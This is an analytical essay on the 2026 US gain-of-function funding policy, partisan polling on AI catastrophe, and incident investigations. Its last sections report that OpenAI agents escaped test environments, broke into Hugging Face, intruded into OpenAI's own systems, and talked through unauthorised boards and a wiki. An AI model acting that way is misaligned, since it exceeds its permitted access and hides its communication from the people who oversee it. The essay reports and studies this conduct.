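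Suppose a team wants to help lettuce growers by comparing how a mild leaf mould grows in cool and warm greenhouses. Over a season the mould might adapt to the warmth and survive better, which would make it more stable. One specialist puts the chance of this at 1 percent, another at 10 percent and a third at 30 percent, and all three estimates could be reasonable. The 1 percent is perhaps "highly unlikely" and the 10 percent perhaps "non-trivial", but the policy has no number for deciding whether 30 percent is a substantial risk or still only a potential one.

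Most people would call this study harmless, and the requirement of serious consequences for society ought to exclude it. But that requirement also depends on what "could" happen, and the government's examples include trade losses in farming, so a cautious university lawyer might not want to rely on the exclusion.

A study that seemed safe when it was planned can also become prohibited once the result comes in, because the definition includes research that "achieves" an outcome. The scientist must then stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise the change can also lose the funding. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, objected in comments to *Science* that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. AI developers would have the same problem with a rule that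 banned training any system with a "substantial risk" of dangerous abilities, since they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

Other passages add to the confusion. A scientist whose study falls into the potential category must write a risk mitigation plan before the independent body will consider it. Yet according to the definitions, this is "not a plan on how to allow for" potential dangerous research, although the review exists to allow some of it. On the first page, the government describes dangerous gain-of-function research as something it should never support, but in a footnote to the definition it tells readers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. It's unclear whether a large enough benefit takes a study out of the prohibited category.

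The 2024 policy wasn't precise either, since "reasonably anticipated" is also a judgement of likelihood. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a review of the federal rules from 2012 onwards, finds ambiguities in all of them. But a scientist who misjudged the boundary under the 2024 policy would mostly have faced too much review or too little. Now the boundary determines whether research is eligible for government funding at all, and the penalties for a mistake are severe.

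### The paused projects

The government began stopping research long before it finished the definitions. Two days after the order, the NIH told grant holders to look for possible cases themselves (*Implementation Update*, 2025). On June 18 it issued a second notice on terminating or suspending such research, and institutions had until June 30 to review all their work (Elliott, 2025). That gave them twelve days to apply a definition that several experts had already called vague.

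Press accounts usually say that about 40 projects are on hold, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. The number comes from a summer 2026 report in *Science*, available in Huxiu's Chinese translation, in which the NIH said that 40 projects it had paused in 2025 would stay paused. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, did its own count in 2025 and found at least 22 tuberculosis awards among a total of more than 40. It also described a letter in which the NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. *Science* reports that the NIH later paused at least several more studies, but it is unclear how many of the 172 it stopped.

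Tuberculosis is a surprising disease to find at the top of this list. It kills many people, but scientists don't usually consider it a candidate for a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. It may be there because drug resistance is a central problem in tuberculosis research and also one of the seven outcomes. Some of the other paused projects studied antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, without using pathogens directly. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) wrote to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that were "alarmed" by the suspensions (ASM, 2025).

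The suspension of these forty projects suggests that the definition covered the wrong research. It doesn't show that infectious-disease research as a whole has stalled, because forty projects are a tiny share of the tens of thousands of grants the NIH supports. The count also leaves out experiments that scientists decided not to propose.

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end when agencies have issued their guidance and set up the independent review body. Agencies had 120 days to issue the guidance, until November 17 counting from the policy's date of July 20, or November 25 counting from its release on July 28. The review body was due within 90 days, by October 26 at the latest.

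The agencies seem to have missed both deadlines. Neither the guidance nor the body had appeared in the news by early December, and when the law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy on November 17, it mentioned no guidance. This isn't proof, since an agency can publish a document without anybody reporting it. The policy also contradicts itself, because another passage gives agencies 180 days for guidance, which would run until mid-January 2027. (The NIH did publish a draft biosafety policy in August, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), but that is a separate set of rules for biohazards in general.)

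Because of the delay, only the strict part of the policy is working. A project that the government might allow after independent review has to wait for reviewers who apparently haven't been appointed.

### Too loose and too strict

According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 order. He was less sure about the resulting 2026 policy, saying in the *Science* report that the possible ways of carrying it out "range from too permissive to too restrictive". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes the opening of that report.

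The policy can be too strict or too lax because so much depends on the scientist's own first judgement. The lead researcher on each proposal must declare in writing whether it involves dangerous or potentially dangerous research. Someone who wrongly answers no may put the university's funding at risk, while someone who wrongly answers yes faces extra paperwork and a review that may take 90 days. Careful institutions will therefore submit a lot of harmless research for review, or drop it. But a scientist who is sure the danger is negligible can answer no and carry on. The funding agency is supposed to catch the mistake, but the independent body may audit no more than 25 percent of these answers each year.

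Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. She told *Science* that the administration treats scientists as the enemy and is betting that no serious outbreak will occur during its term. Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) replies that the NIH has no reason to want this, since it is the agency with the money to spend on such research. Gronvall can't show what officials intended, but vague rules with heavy penalties could discourage research whether or not anyone meant them to.

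ASM also objects to the broad definitions. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit research. Wain-Hobson dismisses this as a profession defending its privileges, and points out that most of the seven outcomes come from a respected 2004 report on research that could be misused. He is right that politicians didn't invent the list. But the 2004 report used its categories to decide which experiments needed a closer look, and categories that work well for that can be much too broad for deciding what to ban.

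Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. In the *Wall Street Journal* he compared it to the care the physicist Enrico Fermi took before the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942. By his account, Fermi went ahead only after calculating that the chance of blowing up Chicago was zero, and federally funded biologists will now take the same care. But they can't use Fermi's method, because nobody has managed to calculate the risk of a flu experiment in a way that both sides accept. The policy requires them to judge whether a risk is "substantial", but not to calculate it.

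### Did polarization make the rules better or worse?

The argument that the political fight made the rules worse starts with the timing. More than two years of discussion had produced rules that a leading critic of the research graded A minus. The White House ordered them replaced the day before they were due to take effect, so nobody will know how well they would have worked. A year of suspensions under a loose definition followed, and then a policy that kept most of that definition. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had warned in 2025 that the order also threatened research that protects Americans, and the tuberculosis projects bear out that warning.

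Wain-Hobson's account starts earlier, in 2011, when the ferret experiments became public. The government was still debating how to oversee such work when COVID-19 arrived. The advisory board began discussing its latest reforms in January 2020, then paused to work on the pandemic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023). The review committee set up in 2017 had apparently rejected nothing outright. The federal rules did not cover privately funded experiments, a gap that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* described after a dispute over a Boston University study. Wain-Hobson thinks the microbiologists' society could have negotiated reasonable limits at any point in those years, and brought the ban on itself by refusing.

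Critics had complained about the NIH's conflict of interest since the ferret dispute, and Bhattacharya wrote that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework. Political force produced that promise after expert committees had failed to. The new reviewers must have no conflicts of interest, and the government must publish their names.

The body is less independent than it sounds. The funding agencies set it up, its members will include government officials, and it only makes recommendations to the agency that wants to fund the work. The White House has the final say over how agencies carry out the policy. The body will see few projects that a scientist has declared safe, so the person who wants the grant is still the first to judge how dangerous the work is. Whether any of this is an improvement depends on who the members are and how often they say no. The policy requires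 them to publish an annual report, which should give some idea.

The effects of expert process and political pressure are also hard to separate. *Science* reported in 2024 that the pandemic and concern about American-funded research in Wuhan had spurred the Biden administration's rules too. Public alarm had already moved the experts further than they had gone in the previous decade. The partisan fight added the outright ban, the independent body and the heavier penalties, along with a year in which officials stopped projects before they had worked out what they were prohibiting. Officials could have added the ban and the body to the 2024 policy while keeping its narrower definitions. On the evidence so far, polarization improved the choice of who should judge the research but made the rules about which research they should judge worse.

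The rules also depend on who is president, because without a law the next administration can replace Trump's policy as he replaced Biden's, and universities would have to start preparing again. A House bill from July 2025, LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB4729* (2025), would write Trump's order into law. The 2026 policy acknowledges that only further legislation can stop privately funded work nationwide. Universities that receive federal money must report such work, but those that receive none are only encouraged to follow the rules.

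## Are claims about AI catastrophe becoming partisan markers?

On September 14, 2026, President Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He later suggested that the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax too, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Seven weeks earlier, his administration had acted on a similar warning, that researchers might accidentally kill a great many people, when it prohibited federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

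Fear of an AI catastrophe would become a partisan marker if Republicans dismissed it to side with Trump and Democrats adopted it to oppose him. Polls give some idea of whether this is happening, but they measure four things that are easy to confuse: worry about AI in general, opinion of AI companies, support for regulation, and belief that AI could destroy humanity. For example, a parent might detest OpenAI and want strict rules for chatbots but find the idea that AI could cause human extinction absurd.

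### Worry about AI in general

For several years Republicans were the more worried party. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that Democrats had become equally worried, with about half of each party more concerned than excited about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, also found almost no difference between the parties. They published in June 2026 but surveyed people in October 2025, so their result doesn't show whether the parties still agreed in summer 2026.

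Polls taken in 2026 show Democrats as more worried. The table includes an NBC News poll reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), an AP-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. It also includes *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy body that favours regulation and recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join.

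| Poll | Sample | Answer counted | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, published November 2025 | US adults | More concerned than excited | 50% | 51% |
| University of Wisconsin, October 2025 | 2,519 adults | Very or extremely risky for society | 47% | 49% |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Negative view of AI | 33% | 56% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | More concerned than excited | 52% | 61% |
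| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast | about half | about three-quarters |
| ABC/*Post*/Ipsos, October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Bad for society | 47% | 63% |

The gap grew from almost nothing to between 9 and 25 points, but the questions differ too much to give an exact figure. The smallest gap in 2026 comes from the institute, whose question was the closest to Pew's. Republicans' answers also depend on the wording. In the NBC poll, 33 percent of them viewed AI positively, 33 percent viewed it negatively, and the rest did neither. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters that April, almost everyone picked a side, and 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, according to the network's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. Many Republicans evidently have no strong feelings about AI but will pick a side when a pollster asks them to.

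### Opinion of the companies

Republicans and Democrats rated OpenAI about equally in 2024. By May 2026, its reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans, according to Axios's annual Harris poll on the country's most visible brands. The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

Anthropic's partisan gap was only one point. This counts against the idea that claims about AI catastrophe have become partisan, because Anthropic is the company most closely associated with such warnings and had already quarrelled publicly with the Trump administration. If Republicans were punishing people for these warnings, Anthropic's score among Republicans should have been lower. But Harris polled before Trump's "hoax" post, and many respondents may have known the company's chatbot without knowing what its chief executive says about extinction.

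Distrust of AI company leaders is common anyway. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in them.

### Support for regulation

When the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the October poll for ABC and the *Post*, the figures were 80 and 54 percent. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* correctly says that majorities of both parties want more regulation, but it describes the party gap in the Annenberg survey as "almost nothing", even though the figures it reports differ by 24 points.

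The AI Policy Institute found a much smaller gap. When it asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans chose the standards. The institute's aims and its sample are reasons for caution, and "no regulation" is an unpopular alternative. The questions also measure different things, since asking whether the government has done enough invites voters to judge Trump, who runs it, and asking about a rule doesn't.

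The October poll shows how much naming Trump widens the partisan gap. The Pulse of NH reports that 80 percent of MAGA Republicans and 49 percent of other Republicans approved of how Trump was handling AI. MAGA supporters make up about six in ten Republicans, so roughly 68 percent of the party approved. At most 8 percent of Democrats approved, since 92 percent disapproved. The gap was about 60 points, more than twice the gap on whether the government regulates enough.

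### Belief that AI could destroy humanity

Pollsters have rarely measured this belief by party. Two polls from the autumn of 2026 did, but they used different questions, and neither tracked change over time.

Politico commissioned the earlier one from Public First, a London research firm that shares its name with an American political committee. The firm questioned 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15 and sorted them by how they had voted in 2024. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives these results:

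| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate | 27% | 29% |
| **At least moderate** | **61%** | **72%** |

The share of people who were most frightened was the same on both sides. More than half of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, even though Trump was calling it a hoax that same week.

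Ipsos conducted the second poll for ABC and the *Post* from October 9 to 13, using a panel recruited by random sampling. It found that 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Ipsos asked only half of its sample some of the questions, but even then a 16-point gap would be too large to be due to chance.

The polls can't show that Trump's post widened the gap between September and October, because small changes in wording have very large effects on the results. Quinnipiac reported on September 30 that 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could "potentially threaten human survival". Two weeks later, only 33 percent told Ipsos that the risk of extinction was high. A difference that large is much more likely to come from the wording than from a change in opinion over two weeks.

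The AI Policy Institute's figures on losing control of AI are even harder to interpret. Eighty-seven percent of Democratic voters and 82 percent of Republican voters agreed with a single statement that the risk was serious and that Congress should ensure that somebody addresses it. Some may have agreed with only half of the statement, and losing control of an AI system would not necessarily kill anyone.

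A better way to judge the extinction gap is to compare it with the other gaps in the October poll, because the same pollster asked all the questions in the same week.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 36% | 66% | 30 |
| Government doing too little to regulate AI | 54% | 80% | 26 |
| Against a new data centre in own community | 58% | 81% | 23 |
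| AI is bad for society | 47% | 63% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction | 24% | 40% | 16 |
| High risk of people being unable to decide things without AI | 55% | 68% | 13 |

Democrats are more negative about AI than Republicans on every item. The gap on extinction is the same size as the gap on whether AI is bad for society, so extinction doesn't stand out as a point of partisan disagreement. The gap is nearly twice as large on inequality, an issue that divided the parties long before people worried about chatbots.

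A gap in belief between the parties also doesn't prove that people hold the belief out of party loyalty. A Democrat might think that a good government could prevent an AI catastrophe but that this one won't, and so estimate a higher risk. A Republican who trusts Trump to stop the companies in time would estimate a lower one. Both would be reasoning sensibly from their opinions of the president, although those opinions depend heavily on their party.

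### How the parties changed places

The clearest evidence of a reversal comes from a question that Pew Research Center asked in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in February 2026. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the answers. The table shows the share with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
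|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Republicans used to be 16 points more doubtful than Democrats about the government's ability to regulate AI, and are now 13 points less doubtful. Democrats moved further than Republicans. Much of this shift reflects opinion of whoever is in office, and Pew would probably find the same flip if it asked about regulating something other than AI. The second row is more interesting because its question is about the companies and doesn't mention the government. The parties agreed on that question in 2024 and were 12 points apart two years later.

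Older polls suggest a similar change in whether people expect AI to benefit them personally. The Blaze's *Progressives and conservatives have competing visions for technology's future* cites a Biden-era survey in which 66 percent of Democrats expected advances in AI to benefit them personally, and Republicans were more skeptical about its effect on society. By October 2026, 55 percent of Democrats told Ipsos that AI was bad for them personally, while 57 percent of Republicans said it was good.

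The change of president is only one possible cause. Several technology billionaires became prominent supporters of Trump in the same period, and John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios that the reputations of all the AI firms except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". Companies were also building data centres near people's homes. The share of Democrats who were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in September 2026, according to an AP poll reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Each of these would have made Democrats warier of AI even if Trump had said nothing about it.

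None of them has much to do with whether an AI system could escape human control. The case for worrying about that changed little between 2024 and 2026, except that the evidence of what the systems could do grew stronger, which should have moved both parties in the same direction.

The nature of a risk therefore doesn't determine which party will worry about it. Opponents of the ferret experiments asked for the kind of precaution that American environmentalists usually want, but Republicans eventually enacted it. Fear of AI could have suited Republicans just as well, since it is partly a fear of a few Californian companies making decisions for everyone else, and some prominent conservatives have taken it up for that reason.

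### What party leaders say

Trump's message was not entirely consistent. Before he called catastrophe a hoax, he told reporters that "we can put guardrails", though he blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes his later claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests that he saw some risk in AI development. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) notes that he revoked Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026.

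Two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump invited technology executives to the White House, where six companies signed an accord on superintelligence. They made legally unenforceable promises to adopt internal controls and use outside auditors. The accord fits Trump's opposition to regulation because it leaves the companies to police themselves, but it is harder to reconcile with his claim that the danger is imaginary. A Republican looking to him for guidance in October could have concluded either that superintelligence was a fantasy or that it was real and Trump had dealt with it.

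Other leading Republicans avoided calling the danger a hoax and made arguments that someone who thinks AI is dangerous could accept. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he thought it would make America lose the race to China, but said he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

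Some Republicans openly want stricter AI rules. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, proposed that the government test the most advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has defended states' right to regulate AI against federal attempts to override it. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the right, headlined a forum in Washington with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders the day after the "hoax" post. These are also cues, from people many Trump supporters trust.

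Leading Democrats and their allies are more uniformly worried, but about many different things. Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Senator Chris Van Hollen wants to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards exist. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned extinction in his November victory speech, but as part of an attack on "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning about their own products. Democratic candidates said far more about data centres, jobs and billionaires than about extinction.

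The vote most often cited as proof of bipartisan agreement came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws that Republican leaders had put into Trump's budget bill. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an article by political scientists in the Cobb County Courier, points out that the senators' position matched that of most Americans, who want regulation. But the result exaggerates how much senators agreed. A compromise had collapsed shortly before the vote, and even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the moratorium, then voted to remove it. Senators could also oppose the moratorium to protect children, musicians or the powers of their own states without having any opinion about catastrophe.

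### Where the election money went

Two networks of political committees with money from the AI industry spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. They disagreed about regulation, but neither was tied to a single party.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Backers | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
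| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The results are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The results don't show that voters preferred the group's position, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI.

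The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, each supported candidates from both parties. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that Leading the Future's spending had helped a mix of Democrats and Republicans. Its most expensive race was a June Democratic primary, where it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Public First also backed Republicans, including Celeste Maloy of Utah, who wants the government to evaluate AI systems for nuclear risks. The Democrats it backed did better than the Republicans, several of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

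The spending didn't always succeed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulation. In South Carolina, committees linked to the network spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

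Individual donors were more partisan than the committees. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in each case mostly to Republicans. Many Democrats campaigned against such donors and won. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives in the House, said afterwards that the new Democratic majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas.

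If Democrats spend the next two years investigating AI companies while Trump defends them, voters will hear about AI mainly as a fight between the parties. That could do more to divide opinion by party than the committees' advertisements did. The virus followed a similar path once Republicans began to investigate Fauci. However, most Republicans would first have to change their minds about some of what they have been told. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which most Republican voters shared the Democrats' complaint and opposed a new data centre in their area, but still voted for Republican candidates.

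### Do party cues change minds about AI?

An experiment could separate people who follow their leaders from people who already agreed with them, which a poll can't do. Researchers could show two random groups the same statement that AI catastrophe is a hoax, name Trump as its author to only one group, and then ask both how likely a catastrophe is. Any difference would come from the name. Repeating this with a warning from Bannon would be useful, because Republicans might follow a warning as readily as a dismissal.

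There is little experimental evidence of this kind about AI so far. Party leaders probably can influence views on AI, since people in the seven-country experiment on pandemic plans preferred whatever their own party's leaders proposed. But that experiment tested support for policies. Leaders may have less influence on whether people believe AI will kill everyone, or more if people have never thought about it.

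*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment planned for August to November 2026, could show whether thinking about identity changes which effects of AI people care about. Participants say what they expect from AI, reflect on a part of their identity (such as their economic position), and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The experiment won't show whether a party leader can change anyone's estimate of catastrophe, since its policy questions are about inequality, retraining, national security and discrimination.

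*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, published by PsyPost, describes research on jobs in which people's opinions about AI's economic effects already followed their existing political preferences. This suggests that party cues are more likely to work on economic questions, where supporters already have a position, than on whether software can be kept under control, where Republicans, for example, have no traditional party position.

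Trump posted on the second day of Politico's three-day September poll, so the pollsters could compare Republicans who answered before the post with those who answered after it. The comparison would be rough because different people answer on different days, and because Amodei's essay and Trump's earlier remarks were already in the news when the poll began.

### How far the sorting has gone

It would be premature to call belief in AI catastrophe a partisan marker, though the parties have clearly begun to divide over AI in general. Democrats were no more worried than Republicans in 2025 and are now more worried on almost every measure. Opinions of how Trump handles AI split by party, as expected for any question about Trump. Democrats are also more likely to believe in catastrophe, but this gap is no larger than the one in general dislike of AI, and a quarter of Republicans saw a high risk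 of extinction a month after Trump called it a hoax.

Opinion on the virus's origin shows that a modest party gap may not last. The gap was 16 points in the first of three polls, 7 in the second and 32 in the third. After the second poll, the dispute would have seemed to be fading. The party gap on AI extinction risk in October 2026 was also 16 points. Votes in Congress were no better as a guide, since the House voted unanimously on the Wuhan intelligence only three years before senators split by party over Fauci. The agreement behind the 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws may prove just as temporary.

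Pollsters could get better evidence by repeatedly asking one identically worded question about catastrophe and reporting the answers by party. If the belief is becoming a partisan marker, the party gap on that question should grow faster than the gap in general worry about AI. It should also grow most among people who follow politics closely, because they hear the most partisan cues. Pollsters could also track how answers change when a political leader changes position. If Trump announced next year that superintelligence threatened the country, and Republican fear jumped while Democratic fear fell without any new evidence about the systems, the change would be hard to explain except as a response to partisan cues.

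The same could happen when the presidency changes hands. The partisan split on Pew's question about regulation reversed between Biden and Trump, and it will probably reverse again under a Democratic president. If the split on whether AI could cause extinction reverses with it, people's answers will have reflected who was president.

Some people give their party's answer in surveys without believing it. On other subjects, researchers can test for this by paying participants for correct answers, which usually makes Democrats and Republicans agree more about facts. This method can't be used for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay if they came true. But researchers could ask about past events, such as whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI admits. If Republicans and Democrats began to disagree about that, partisan sorting would have gone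 much further than it has now.

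## What might keep a dispute about catastrophic risk from dividing by party?

Republicans and Democrats haven't yet settled into opposite beliefs about AI catastrophe. People who followed the virus dispute have suggested measures that might keep them from doing so, including investigating accidents quickly, leaving risk assessment to people with nothing to gain from it, arguing in public, and taking more care over how scientists talk. Nobody has tested any of these as a remedy for partisan division over a catastrophic risk. The evidence comes from the virus and AI disputes and from experiments on related subjects, such as vaccines and pollution audits.

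### Investigate quickly and keep the records

A prompt investigation is meant to establish what happened before party leaders commit to a version of it, but there was no such investigation in Wuhan. Chinese officials closed the Huanan market on January 1, 2020, and the live wild animals were gone before scientists could test them. On January 3, China's health commission told laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples of the new virus, which an official later defended as a safety measure. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had already taken its database of virus samples offline in September 2019, and later blamed hackers. In June 2020, the NIH removed some early virus sequences from an American archive because the Chinese researchers who had submitted them asked it to. Jesse Bloom noticed a year later and recovered some of them from cloud storage.

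The WHO sent a team to Wuhan in January 2021, which asked for the individual records of 174 early patients and received a summary. In a joint report, the team and Chinese scientists judged a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, but the WHO's director-general said the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough. He proposed a second phase that would include audits of the laboratories, and China rejected the plan in July 2021. By 2025 the WHO's advisers were still asking for hundreds of early virus sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about safety in the city's laboratories.

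The missing records concern both the market and the laboratories, so their absence doesn't favour either hypothesis. Supporters of each hypothesis could assume that China was hiding the evidence for it.

The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face went much faster. Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. It found the evidence on July 20 and publicly admitted responsibility on July 21. By July 29 it was working with METR, the security company CrowdStrike and the AI safety organization Redwood Research (OpenAI, 2026). On August 26 OpenAI published 37 pages of findings, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own.

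| | Wuhan | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside investigators arrived** | January 2021, about 13 months after the first known cases | July 29, 2026, nine days after OpenAI found that its agents were responsible |
| **Time on site** | Four weeks, half of it in quarantine | Six days, over three visits |
| **Records they saw** | Summaries of early cases | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
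| **Who could limit the inquiry** | China's government | OpenAI |

OpenAI limited the outside investigation reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators could study how the agents behaved from late June to July 13, but not the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how well OpenAI had investigated itself. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, so the investigators stated on the first page that, apart from the cuts they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This arrangement lets a company keep information secret, but it tells readers when that information was important to the conclusions.

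They also admitted that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time, and that this concern had affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, but investigators whom a company had to let in wouldn't have needed to worry about future invitations.

In September, senators from both parties demanded more information. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and accused OpenAI of redacting important details. He complained that the outside investigators couldn't question the model behind 95 percent of the agents' activity, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of that model too. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote separately to ask about other attempts to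 evade safeguards. By then Reuters had found activity that the August reports had not revealed. OpenAI's agents had also communicated through a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

Hawley's subcommittee belongs to a committee that had split along party lines over Anthony Fauci only weeks earlier, but the subcommittee's September 30 hearing did not split that way. Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their systems cause, and Democrats on the panel wanted binding rules. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would let China take the lead. But nobody disputed whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had acknowledged within a week that they were its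 own. If OpenAI had denied responsibility for a year, one party might have backed the accusation and the other the denial.

That is only a guess, since OpenAI, unlike Fauci, also had no history as a partisan villain. And complete records can't settle an argument about policy. Missing documents didn't cause Republicans to stop trusting Fauci, which happened while he and Trump were fighting over masks and reopening.

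### Could a company withhold what China withheld?

OpenAI could largely control the investigation. It chose whom to admit, how long they could stay and what they could see, and it could have admitted nobody. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune (2026) argues that the US needs a regulator with the power to make AI companies hand over evidence.

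A company has less control over records than a government does. Other people may hold some of them, as Hugging Face did. It disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and published its own technical account four weeks before OpenAI did. Congress can also order a company to produce documents, as can American courts during a lawsuit, whereas the WHO could only ask China for them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI the day before the Senate hearing. But these powers work slowly, and Sam Altman declined the subcommittee's invitation to testify.

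An incident that harms nobody outside the company would be easier to hide. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the public heard about it only in August, from OpenAI's own staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs that models were escaping their test environments. If the models had never reached another company's servers, outsiders might never have found out.

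California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began during a test, so a company could argue that it didn't have to report a similar attack.

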